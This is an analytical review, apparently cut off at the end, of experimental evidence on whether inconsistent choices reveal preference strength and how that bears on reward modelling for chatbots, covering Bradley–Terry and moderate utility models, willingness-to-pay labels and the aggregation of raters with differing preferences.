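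Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe Agranov and Ortoleva's 2017 experiment, in which eighty people chose between pairs of lotteries, seeing each pair three times with other pairs in between. Ninety per cent contradicted themselves at least once. On a fourth showing, they could pay a small amount to let a coin decide, and 29 per cent did so at least once. In a later part, participants saw the same pair three times in a row, after being told this would happen, and 71 per cent still varied their answers at least once. This is hard to explain as noise, since a person's impression of a lottery has little time to change between showings. Agranov and Ortoleva also reported that differences in expected utility were poor predictors of which choices varied.

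Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute that last finding to how the lotteries were chosen. Agranov and Ortoleva had sorted most of their pairs into "easy" and "hard". The expected values of the two lotteries differed by $15 to $60 in the easy pairs and by at most $7.25 in the hard ones. They selected the pairs using a pretest, and labelled a pair hard if people split evenly on it and took a long time to choose, which usually indicates nearly equal utilities. Their statistical analysis included both the labels and the utility differences. Because the labels already recorded whether the difference was large or small, the differences themselves could explain little more. In the same data, more than a third of choices on hard pairs were inconsistent, compared with fewer than 7 per cent on easy pairs.

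To fill the gap, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ran a first experiment with 103 students and 37 pairs of lotteries, 30 of them new and mostly of intermediate difficulty. Each student saw each pair four times, never twice in a row. The researchers estimated utilities from 20 other pairs. Students varied their answers on 50 per cent of hard pairs, 16 per cent of the new pairs and 1.5 per cent of easy pairs. Across the 37 pairs, the rank correlation between average consistency and average utility difference was 0.71.

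That correlation describes averages over a hundred people. For a single student and a single pair, the utility difference accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in consistency, partly because four repetitions are a crude measure. In 81 per cent of cases the student gave the same answer all four times. But a developer trying to learn how strongly one rater felt about one comparison would face the same difficulty.

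One pair was an exception to the general pattern. Students chose between 103 points and 98 points, both guaranteed, and only 4 of the 103 students ever wavered, even though some of the hard pairs had a gap of about the same size. If noise disturbed every option equally, as in the plain random utility model, students should have wavered here too. One option is better in every possible outcome, which makes the choice easy even when the advantage is small.

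### Urns and coins

The first experiment also tested directly whether students varied their choices because they wanted a mixture of the two lotteries. After the repeated choices, they went through the 37 pairs again and picked one of five urns for each. Each urn held four balls, each standing for one of the two lotteries, and the urns ranged from all four balls for one lottery to all four for the other. A student who wanted a three-to-one mixture could choose that urn at no cost, and could also have produced the same mixture exactly in her four earlier choices.

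Students picked a mixed urn in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. The urn matched the proportions of their earlier choices in only 15 per cent of these cases. An exact match is a demanding standard, since a student who wanted an even mixture and tossed a mental coin each time would choose each option exactly twice only 37.5 per cent of the time. The table therefore compares the results with those expected from mental coins weighted in the same proportions as the urns.

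| Earlier choices, where the student later picked a mixed urn | Expected from mental coins | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as the urn | 41% | 15% |
| Same lottery all four times | 25% | 61% |

Most students who asked for a mixture of lotteries had not varied their answers when choosing for themselves. In about half of the 716 cases where a student had varied her answers, she later turned down a free mixture and picked an urn with only one lottery in it.

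The second experiment offered a free coin toss alongside the two lotteries. Its 225 online participants saw each pair once unchanged and once with a "tax" that halved every prize, bringing the lotteries closer in value. They chose the coin toss in 5.5 per cent of cases with the tax and 4.7 per cent without it. The direction fits the theory, but the effect is small, and halving the prizes may also have made people care less about the decision.

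In the third experiment, 221 people saw seven of the pairs eight times each. Four of those showings offered a coin toss, which was free once and cost 10p, 30p or 50p the other times. People took the free toss 11.9 per cent of the time and the paid ones 4.5 per cent, and 165 of the 221 never paid. When no coin was offered, they were inconsistent on 32 per cent of pairs. Deliberate mixing, at least in a form people would pay for, was therefore much rarer than inconsistency. The experiment showed no clear link between the utility difference and use of the coin, but it used only seven pairs, none of intermediate difficulty.

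Agranov and Ortoleva can still claim that many people randomise on purpose when the opportunity is obvious. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept this and find the evidence from questions repeated in a row convincing, although they note that warning people about repetitions might prompt them to vary their answers. They also found some deliberate variation in their third experiment. Ninety per cent of participants noticed that pairs were repeated, and 31 people said they had not tried to be consistent. Ten of the 31 described hedging, such as spreading their choices because only one would count for payment. But when repetitions are spread out over a session, noise seems to explain most of the variation in answers.

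Even if more of the variation were deliberate, developers could probably still use consistency to rank preferences by strength. In the first experiment, students picked mixed urns for 49 per cent of hard pairs and 1.5 per cent of easy ones, so deliberate mixing was also concentrated where the options were close. But developers could not convert choice frequencies into numerical measures of strength. If a rater picks A nine times in ten because she likes that mixture, the log-odds of 2.20 do not measure how much better A is.

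### Asking people how strong their preferences are

The other experiments with lotteries infer preference strength from an estimated utility function, but Butler and colleagues asked participants to report it. Their 138 participants made 100 choices between lotteries and rated the strength of each preference on a slider, labelled from "slightly better" to "very much better" on each side. No money depended on the slider, so people could have moved it carelessly, but their answers followed the prizes closely. When the alternative was a 90 per cent chance of £10, for example, people's preference for a sure amount weakened steadily as that amount fell from £10 to £4, and then turned into a preference for the lottery.

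Most pairs came up more than once, so the slider reports can also be used to check the assumption of equal noise. Butler and colleagues looked at 20 pairs in which one lottery was plainly better, either by a little or by a lot. In one half of the sample, a person's two reports on the same pair differed by an average of 0.70 of a category when the advantage was small and 1.04 categories when it was large. Reports also varied more when the screen layout made the advantage harder to spot. Stronger preferences can thus come with more noise, which would make choice frequencies understate their strength.

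Changing the alternative could even reverse which of two lotteries people rated more favourably. One group rated a 25 per cent chance of £40 slightly more favourably than a 90 per cent chance of £10 when the alternative was a sure £8, but clearly less favourably when it was a sure £4. In a Fechnerian model with constant noise, the lottery with the higher utility should do better against both amounts. Butler and colleagues suggest that the reversal occurs because the 90 per cent chance of £10 is more similar to a sure amount, and so easier to compare with one.

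Stated strength also has a weakness, because people may confuse it with confidence. Participants pushed the slider all the way to the end 1,359 times, and in almost two-thirds of those cases one lottery was plainly better than the other, sometimes by only £1. They were probably reporting how sure they were. A rater might likewise mark an answer as "much better" when the only difference is a small but undeniable error. Strong ratings and consistent choices would then go together even if neither measured how much the error mattered.

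Response times offer another check, one that doesn't rely on self-reports. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) describes two experiments in which people faced every choice twice. In one, 39 people chose between a sure amount and an even chance of two other amounts. The median response time was 2.36 seconds for first choices they later reversed and 1.4 seconds for those they later repeated. In the other, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later, and the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. Slow choices were still more likely to be reversed after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for the estimated difference in value between the options.

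They also found that a single response time contains some information about strength of preference. In another experiment, all 61 participants first chose whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Among the 44 who declined, those who declined faster were generally more averse to losses across the experiment's 30 choices, with a rank correlation of 0.43. These results give the premise a different kind of support, because the time someone takes on the first occasion cannot depend on the answer they give on the second. But Konovalov and Krajbich warn that the findings may not extend to slower and more complex decisions, and comparing two chatbot answers is usually slower and more complex than the choices they studied.

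### Repeated judgements of chatbot answers

There is much less evidence about chatbot answers, partly because few datasets ask a rater the same question twice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares ratings on similar questions instead. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the typical rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the similar pairs she rated. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, the share was about a third. The paper treats this as a sign that many ratings may not express a stable preference. But a rater may have had good reasons to score similar questions differently, since they are not identical.

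*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study of whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it remembers about them, along with a small retest. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories and compared two answers to each, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They could mark either answer as "much better" or "slightly better", or call the two about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same comparisons again without seeing their earlier verdicts.

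| First verdict | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The difference is in the direction the premise predicts. If all comparisons within a row have the same choice probability, and ties are ignored, a rater who picks one answer with probability p agrees with herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². A rate of 73.9 per cent then corresponds to p = 0.85, and 58.6 per cent to p = 0.71. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the utility differences are 1.70 and 0.88, so a "much better" preference would be about twice as strong as a "slightly better" one.

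The sample is far too small to support that figure. The gap between the two rates is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.739 × 0.261 / 46 + 0.586 × 0.414 / 29) = 0.112,

or about 11 points. The 95 per cent interval runs from −7 to +37 points, so the data are compatible with no difference at all and also with a very large one. If stated strength had no bearing on consistency, a gap at least this big in either direction would still turn up in about one study in six. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats the 75 comparisons as independent when they come from only ten people, some of whom may be more consistent than others.

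The tie option also makes the result harder to interpret. A rater who moves one step down from "much better" still prefers the same answer, but one who moves one step down from "slightly better" lands on "about the same", which the study counts as a failure to agree. Some of the 12 failures in the "slightly better" row may therefore be ties and not reversals. Forcing a choice on the second occasion would remove this problem. A study would also need roughly 150 comparisons in each row to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points, and more if each rater contributed several.

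## Easy comparisons and important differences

The argument's second premise is that only the utility difference between two answers affects how often a rater picks the better one. Whitfill and Slocum dispute this with two imagined pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers differ only in that one has an obvious spelling error. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would pick the better answer almost every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would give the two improvements the same importance.

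Saturation hides how strong the strongest preferences are, but easy comparisons can also make a weak preference look stronger than a strong one. Suppose a rater picks a correctly spelt answer over one with a single misspelt word 99 times in 100, and picks the clearer of two quite different explanations 75 times in 100. The Bradley–Terry formula makes the first preference about four times as strong as the second (4.60 against 1.10), although most people would care more about the explanation. In a Fechnerian model, choices are 99% consistent only when the utility difference is large compared with the noise, and one misspelt word hardly seems a large difference.

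### Utility differences divided by distance

The spelling error is easy to judge because nothing else differs between the two answers. He and Natenzon, in *Moderate Utility*, study a family of models that allow for this. The probability of choosing a over b is

P(a, b) = F((u(a) − u(b)) / d(a, b)),

where F is a rising curve such as the logistic, and d(a, b) measures how different the two options are. It has to behave like a distance on a map: it is zero only between an option and itself, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third option is never shorter than the direct route. If every pair of options is equally far apart, the formula reduces to a Fechnerian model.

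Distance can come from noise that affects similar options in similar ways. Two drafts that differ by one word share almost everything a rater might like or dislike on a given day, so an impatient mood lowers her opinion of both and leaves the comparison unchanged. In a version of Thurstone's model that He and Natenzon cover, d is the standard deviation of the difference between the two noise terms. If each term has a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is c, then d = √(2 − 2c). The table compares two near-identical drafts with two answers that take different approaches.

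| | Near-identical drafts | Different approaches |
|---|---|---|
| True utility difference | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Correlation of the noise | 0.99 | 0 |
| Distance | 0.14 | 1.41 |
| How often the rater picks the better answer | 98% | 76% |
| Difference inferred by Bradley–Terry | 4.1 | 1.2 |

The second preference is more than three times as strong as the first, but someone who converted the frequencies with the Bradley–Terry formula would conclude that the first is stronger.

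Elimination by aspects, another model in the family, treats each option as a bundle of merits with different weights. Merits that both options share cancel out, so the chance of choosing a is the weight of the merits that only a has, divided by the total weight of the merits that only one option has. The correctly spelt answer has one small merit that its rival lacks, and the rival has no unshared merits, so a rater picks the correct spelling every time, however little spelling matters to her. Suppose an accurate medical answer has merits worth 100 units that its rival lacks, while the rival's greater warmth and readability are worth 25. The rater picks the accurate answer 100 times in 125, or 80 per cent of the time, even though it is better by 75 units. On this model the medical correction would look less important than the spelling correction, which is worse than the tie Whitfill and Slocum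 describe.

### Transitivity as a test

Choice frequencies can show whether distance matters. If a beats b 60 per cent of the time and b beats c 80 per cent of the time, strong stochastic transitivity, which every Fechnerian chooser satisfies, requires a to beat c at least 80 per cent of the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires only that a beat c more than 60 per cent of the time. In general, it requires the probability that a beats c to exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities, unless all three are equal.

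The moderate condition follows from the rule about detours. The utility difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c, while the distance between a and c is at most the sum of the corresponding distances. The ratio of utility difference to distance for a and c is therefore at least the smaller of the ratios for the other two pairs. He and Natenzon also prove the converse, that any set of choice probabilities over finitely many options that satisfies moderate transitivity fits a model of this kind.

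In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each of them half the time. A third rectangle was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85 per cent of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time over the other. These results violate strong transitivity. The difference in area was the same in both comparisons, but estimating it from the log-odds of the inmates' choices would make it nearly two and a half times as large in the first.

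Choices between lotteries show the same pattern. In a 2012 experiment, researchers adjusted a safe lottery and a risky one until each of 21 students chose them about equally often. They also offered a third lottery that was plainly better than the safe one. The students chose it over the safe lottery 95 per cent of the time, but over the risky lottery only 78 per cent of the time. Female túngara frogs, choosing between males by their calls, also violated strong transitivity but satisfied moderate transitivity. By contrast, nearly all of Duffy and Smith's sets of lines satisfied strong transitivity, perhaps because lines on a screen differ only in length. Moderate transitivity also allows for Savage's example of the boy, the pony and the two bicycles, since the bicycles are similar and the pony is very different from both.

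Allowing for distance makes intensity much harder to measure. To prove their theorem, He and Natenzon number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on, from worst to best, use these numbers as the utilities, and fit the choice probabilities by adjusting only the distances and the curve. Any frequencies that a moderate utility model can explain are therefore compatible with equal steps in utility from each option to the next. The frequencies still show which option is better, and some facts about which options are closer together, but without further assumptions they give no information about the relative sizes of the steps.

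### Phone plans, lotteries and delayed payments

One such assumption is a formula for distance based on features a researcher can observe. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) propose measuring the distance between options with several attributes by adding up the sizes of the differences on each attribute, in units of value. The ratio of utility difference to distance then equals one option's total advantages minus its total disadvantages, divided by their sum. The ratio is 1 when that option is at least as good as the other in every respect, and falls towards 0 as its advantages and disadvantages come closer to balancing.

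An earlier version of the work, *Similarity and Comparison Complexity* (2024), has an example with three phone plans for a customer who uses 12 gigabytes a month.

| Plan | Flat fee | Price per gigabyte | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $11.00 | $3.35 | $51.20 |
| Second | $32.00 | $1.60 | $51.20 |
| Third | $10.50 | $4.45 | $63.90 |

The first and second plans both save $12.70 a month compared with the third. The first adds 50 cents to the flat fee and saves $13.20 on data, for a ratio of 12.70/13.70, or 0.93. The second adds $21.50 and saves $34.20, for a ratio of 12.70/55.70, or 0.23. The saving is harder to see in the second case.

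Shubatt and Yang tested this with 662 pairs of plans. Online participants tried to choose the cheaper plan for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, and could earn a share of the money they saved. Each made 50 choices and saw ten of the problems again later. The saving was always either $46 or $69 a year, so the ratio varied mainly because of how the plans differed. Participants contradicted themselves on about 5 per cent of repeated problems when one plan was better in nearly every respect, and more than four times as often when the ratio was lowest. The relationship did not change when Shubatt and Yang controlled for the size of the saving.

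This is strong evidence against the second premise, because the experimenters set the values rather than estimating them from choices. Participants picked the wrong plan about 5 per cent of the time on the easiest problems and more than 30 per cent on the hardest. A Bradley–Terry model would convert those two rates into utility differences of 2.94 and 0.85, even though the savings were similar in size.

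People also repeated their errors on the hardest problems more often than chance alone would produce. If everyone had an independent 30 per cent chance of error each time, they would have contradicted themselves 42 per cent of the time. They did so somewhat over 20 per cent of the time. Many people therefore probably made the same mistake twice, perhaps because they used a shortcut such as comparing only the flat fees.

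People also took longer over low-ratio problems and felt less sure of their answers, again after Shubatt and Yang controlled for the saving. Harder trade-offs seem to slow people down even when the amount at stake is the same, so a developer who replaced choice frequencies with response times would still partly be measuring how easy the comparison was.

For lotteries, Shubatt and Yang used existing data on nearly 10,000 problems and measured distance by how differently the two lotteries spread their payoffs. Inconsistency rose from 16 per cent at the highest ratios to nearly 30 per cent at the lowest. In a new experiment with 1,097 choices between payments at different dates, it rose fourfold from about 5 per cent. These results depend on estimated utilities, so they are less decisive than the phone-plan results, but they held up under several models of preference. For lotteries, expected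 utility combined with this kind of noise explained 72 per cent of the variation in choice rates between problems. Cumulative prospect theory, a leading psychological account of risk, explained 59 per cent with ordinary logit noise.

Wilcox (2007), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, reached a similar model from a different starting point. In it, people judge the difference between two lotteries relative to the gap between the best and worst outcomes on offer, so a utility difference of 1 among outcomes that span 10 units affects choice as much as a difference of 10 among outcomes that span 100. Wilcox found that this model explained a well-known set of choices better than models with constant noise did, and especially that it predicted them better. If raters judge answers in the same way, raising the stakes of a whole comparison would not change their consistency.

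Chatbot answers don't come with a short list of priced attributes, so developers could not apply these formulas directly. But the conditions that made phone plans hard to compare are common in important comparisons. A frank answer to a question about drugs may be much more useful than a cautious one and also much riskier. If the extra usefulness adds 100 units of value and the extra risk subtracts 80, elimination by aspects implies that the frank answer will be chosen only 56 per cent of the time, even though it is better by 20 units overall.

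### What the impossibility theorem covers

Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem covers every algorithm that learns only from labels of which response is better. In the proof, two language models differ on two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Since each label records only which response is better, their datasets are identical. Any algorithm must therefore give both developers the same model, so one of them gets the model they don't prefer.

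The datasets are identical only because the labels never vary. If the developers' choices were random and followed the Bradley–Terry formula with constant noise, each would choose more consistently on the prompt that mattered more to them, and with enough repetitions their datasets would differ. So the theorem doesn't rule out inferring intensity from inconsistency. Whitfill and Slocum argue against that inference separately, using the spelling example and noting that most datasets contain only one label per pair.

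The same proof works for random choices under moderate utility models. If the utilities of all the responses to one prompt and the distances between them are multiplied by ten, every ratio of utility difference to distance stays the same, and so does every choice frequency, but the prompt matters ten times as much. Two developers whose preferences differ only in this way would give indistinguishable answers however often they repeated each comparison, yet they might want different models. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know the distances or collect another kind of data.

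### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked raters for their willingness to pay, the most they would spend to get the better response rather than the worse one. Five raters gave more than 25,000 such judgements, which make up the CardinalPrefs dataset. The prompts and responses came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and from a dataset that Anthropic published. Some raters compared the responses using a reference improvement worth 1 unit in place of money. Raters said that naming an amount made each judgement take roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer.

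In one high-value example, one response fully answered a question about data structures and the other was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The rater valued the improvement at 6.34. In a low-value example, two accurate answers about the nuclear family differed mainly in formality and detail, and the improvement was valued at 0.13. These examples suggest that the amounts carry some meaning, but the first comparison was also extremely easy, so it doesn't show whether the high value reflects importance or ease.

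To train on the amounts, Whitfill and Slocum changed the loss to

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²,

where w is the stated amount. They prove that with enough data this method always finds the best available model, provided that the amounts are accurate and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the rater. For most of their experiments they used an equivalent change to direct preference optimisation.

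They also present the distribution of the amounts as evidence against Bradley–Terry. After they adjusted for each rater's typical spread, the amounts were more sharply peaked than a logistic distribution and had thinner tails. This is weak evidence because the Bradley–Terry model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise on a single pair and does not specify how utility differences vary from one pair to another. A dataset with many near-ties would have a peak near zero whatever the link function. Checking the assumption would require the same rater to value the same improvement many times, but the training data contain only one judgement per pair.

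### Whether willingness to pay is a fair test

Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another only on which response was better. They then used each model's scores to predict amounts that neither had seen. The model trained on amounts had a mean squared error 55.92 per cent lower than the other model's. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the amounts were just noise, or if Bradley–Terry already captured intensity.

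The first half of this seems right, since nobody can predict pure noise in new data. The second half doesn't follow, because only one of the models had trained on the quantity being predicted. Suppose raters wrote down larger amounts for longer answers out of habit. The model trained on those amounts would learn the habit and predict them better, even if length had nothing to do with how much the raters cared.

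Squared error also rewards cautious predictions. Imagine two models whose predictions both have a correlation of 0.3 with the true amounts. The first model's predictions vary as widely as the amounts do. The second's are the same predictions shrunk towards the average, as training on squared error encourages. The second model's error is lower by 35 per cent, since

(1 − 0.3²) / (2 × (1 − 0.3)) = 0.65,

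although it contains no extra information. Whitfill and Slocum did rescale the amounts to match the typical spread of Bradley–Terry scores, which deals with the difference in units but not with this advantage. Correlations would have been a better measure than squared errors.

The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review suggesting that real and hypothetical payments usually don't differ greatly. Exaggeration by a constant factor would do no harm, because only relative amounts matter, but uneven exaggeration would be more serious. The raters earned about $15 an hour to judge other people's conversations and would not suffer from bad medical advice themselves, so they had to imagine how much avoiding it would be worth.

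Difficult comparisons can also distort valuations in money. Shubatt and Yang asked 151 people about pairs of lotteries, such as a 98 per cent chance of $4.50 and a 23 per cent chance of $19.50. In direct choices, people tended to take the safer lottery. When they stated what each lottery was worth in cash, they valued the riskier one more highly on average. But people who stated the values as chances of winning $24 valued the safer one more highly. Shubatt and Yang attribute this to people placing an option near the middle of a price list when they find it hard to compare with the listed prices. Raters asked to put a price on a better explanation could do something similar, which would make large improvements look smaller and small ones look larger.

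A more convincing test would use a third measure that neither method trained on. Whitfill and Slocum's first downstream experiment comes close. For each of three prompts on which two models differed, raters chose the better response and gave an amount. They then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the rater's preferred model in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for training on the choices alone. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the amounts led to a model the rater was happy with 44 times and the choices alone did so 16 times (the totals overlap because some raters were indifferent).

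This is good evidence that the stated amounts help with trade-offs between prompts. It is weaker evidence against using choice frequencies, because each prompt had only one label, so the ordinary method could do little more than count wins. Raters may also have reached their overall verdict by adding up the amounts they had just written down. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the true advantage may be smaller.

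The second experiment used simulated preferences, with an existing reward model supplying the true utilities. One method learned from the exact utility differences, and the other learned only which response scored higher. The first method reached about 50 per cent more utility, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the other after 14,000. The plain labels again contained no flips, so they lacked the information that inconsistency is supposed to provide. The experiment shows that exact utility differences are valuable to a developer who has them.

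The third experiment trained a chatbot on the real amounts.

| Measure | Trained on better response only | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
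| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged how important each improvement was and whether it concerned substance or style. There were gains on important matters and losses on style, as one would hope, but the gains were small and the table has no margins of error. When Whitfill and Slocum varied the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the share of preferred responses under training on amounts ranged from 34 to 65 per cent. Training on amounts did at least as well at every setting, but differences of two or three points deserve little weight when results vary this much between settings.

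### Defining intensity as choice frequency

Defenders of the inference from inconsistency can reply that there is no special reason to treat willingness to pay as the true measure of intensity. *Simple Preference Intensity Comparisons* (Gerasimou, 2019) lists several ways to define intensity from data, including survey answers, willingness to pay, response times, physical effort and choice probabilities. Intensity could also be defined as the utility difference divided by distance, which He and Natenzon themselves call the "strength of preference". On that definition, a preference for correct spelling can be as strong as a preference for safe medical advice, and choice frequencies measure strength correctly by definition.

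We can judge a definition only by how well it suits a purpose, and this one works well for predicting choices. If a developer wants to know how often users will pick one answer over another, or which comparisons need more labels to settle, the ratio is the right quantity and it doesn't matter why a rater is consistent.

Choice frequency is much less suitable for ordering preferences by how much is at stake. Gerasimou proposes a notion of intensity that does not require utilities or numerical differences. It requires only that when someone prefers a to b and b to c, their preference for a over c is at least as strong as either of the others. Choice frequencies meet this requirement only if they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, and the frequencies for the students choosing between lotteries did not. Gerasimou also counts saturation against defining intensity by choice frequency, since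 the frequency cannot rise any further once someone always chooses the same option.

Defining preference intensity by raters' choices between responses is least suitable for reinforcement learning, which adds up scores across prompts. Suppose one model corrects a spelling error on each of three prompts, another corrects dangerous medical advice on each of two, and raters pick every corrected answer 99 per cent of the time. The log-odds add up to 13.8 for the first model and 9.2 for the second, so an optimiser would favour the first. A rater choosing between the two models would surely take the second. The definition would then conflict with the same rater's choice between models, which is the choice the developer has to make.

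The best use of comparisons here may be to ask raters directly to choose between corrections on different prompts. A rater could say whether she would rather have the spelling correction on one prompt or the medical correction on another. How consistently she answered would still depend partly on how easy the question was. But in a moderate utility model, the option she chooses more often always has the higher utility, whatever the distance between the options, so her majority answer would show which correction she valued more.

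## Disagreement between people with different preferences

A developer can infer preference strength from a split among many raters only if the raters all value the responses alike, which is the argument's third premise. Otherwise, an even split can come from two groups with strong and opposite preferences.

### What a pooled share measures

Let d be a rater's utility difference between answers A and B, which may vary from rater to rater. If every rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of labels that A wins in a large pooled sample is

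share for A = average of σ(d),

where σ is the logistic curve. A developer who converts this share into a single utility difference acts as though it were σ(average of d). The two are equal if all raters have the same d. Otherwise they usually differ, because saturation means that very strong preferences move the share hardly more than fairly strong ones.

| Raters' utility differences | Average difference | Share for A | Difference inferred from the share |
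|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Half at +5, half at −5 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Half at +4, half at 0 | 2 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 70% at +1, 30% at −10 | −2.3 | 51% | 0.05 |
| 70% at +1, 30% at −100 | −29.3 | 51% | 0.05 |

Suppose two answers differ in value by +5 for half the raters and −5 for the other half. Each rater then picks their preferred answer 99.3 per cent of the time. The labels still split evenly, so the reward model gives both answers the same score, as it would if every rater were indifferent. Equal scores are correct on average for a developer who must show everyone the same answer. But a developer who could show different users different answers would wrongly conclude from these scores that doing so would bring no benefit.

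The 70/30 split is worse, because the inferred difference has the wrong sign. Suppose A answers a question about a worrying symptom with a joke, which 70 per cent of raters mildly enjoy (a utility difference of +1) and 30 per cent find very upsetting (−10). A's share of the labels is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005, or 51 per cent, so the reward model scores the joke slightly higher. But the average utility difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, and if every rater had been at −2.3, A would have won only 9 per cent of the labels. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a more general version of this example, in which the minority's dislike can be of any size. If more than 68.4 per cent of raters are at +1, A wins the pooled vote however much the others dislike it, because they can only choose B every time.

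These comparisons assume that the goal is to maximize average utility, which is disputable. A developer who wants to please as many users as possible on each prompt would be right to prefer the joke. Averaging utilities also requires a common unit, but utilities inferred from choice frequencies are measured in units of each person's own noise. A rater who is merely more consistent would therefore seem to have stronger preferences.

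Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, defend averaging people's utilities by ruling out alternatives. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities changes none of her choices, but it can change who counts as worst off. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off person can therefore give different results for the same choices. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities avoid this problem, and equal weights are the natural default. They add that choosing the weights is a social question and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

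### Why pooled training follows the Borda count

Pooling raters also produces choice frequencies that no single set of scores can fit. If half the raters value three responses at 8, 4 and 0 and the other half value them equally, the first response beats the second 74 per cent of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. A Bradley–Terry model would then predict that the first beats the third 89 per cent of the time, but the actual rate is only 75 per cent. The reward model's scores can therefore only approximate these frequencies, and which scores it learns depends on which responses the developer chose to compare.

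Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell worked out the nature of this compromise in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Suppose the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same pool, and let q(y′) be the share of response y′ in that pool. With unlimited data and a flexible reward model, training stops when, for every response y,

Σ q(y′) P(y over y′) = Σ q(y′) σ(r(y) − r(y′)).

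The left side is y's win rate against a randomly drawn opponent, and the right side is the win rate implied by its score. The right side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Ranking by average win rate is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it.

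The Borda count ranks responses correctly when all raters share the same utilities, but when their utilities differ, the ranking can depend on each response's share of the pool. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, half the raters value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average utility, 5, against 4.5 for the first. If the third response makes up 2 per cent of the pool and the other two share the rest equally, the second has the highest Borda count. At 4 per cent the first does, with the raters' preferences unchanged. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

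The Borda count can also favour a response that nobody likes much. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. The first values long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short. The third values medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, at 1 compared with 1.33 for the others, but they come first because they beat each alternative 50.3 per cent of the time. In each comparison, two types of reader prefer the medium summary by 1 point, while the remaining type prefers the alternative by 3.

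Shirali and colleagues tested how often the pool of alternatives matters in practice, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each possible answer. Changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top answer on 136. They estimated these utilities from how often each group gave each answer, which treats the members of a party as having the same preferences. The results therefore show that the Borda count is sensitive to the pool, but they don't measure how far it departs from people's real average utilities.

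Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, describe a case in which standard training seems to behave better. If exactly one rater labels each pair of responses, every recorded win rate is 0 or 1, and training ranks the responses by how many pairs they win. This is the Copeland rule, which always ranks a response first if it beats every other one. But the "majority" on each pair is then a single rater. A response's expected number of wins is the sum of its probabilities of being chosen over each of the others, so its average number of wins over many such datasets would again give the Borda count. Xiao and colleagues also propose collecting several labels per pair and training only on the majority verdict. Training would then follow the Copeland rule for the raters as a group, but it would discard the vote shares and any information they contain about intensity.

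### How much average utility pooling can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible loss. It puts each user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assumes that a user picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β determines how reliably users pick the response they value more. At β = 4.6, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99 per cent of the time.

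The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility any model could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had. Gölz and colleagues let the number of comparisons grow without limit, so the distortion comes from the kind of data and the method rather than a shortage of data.

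If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

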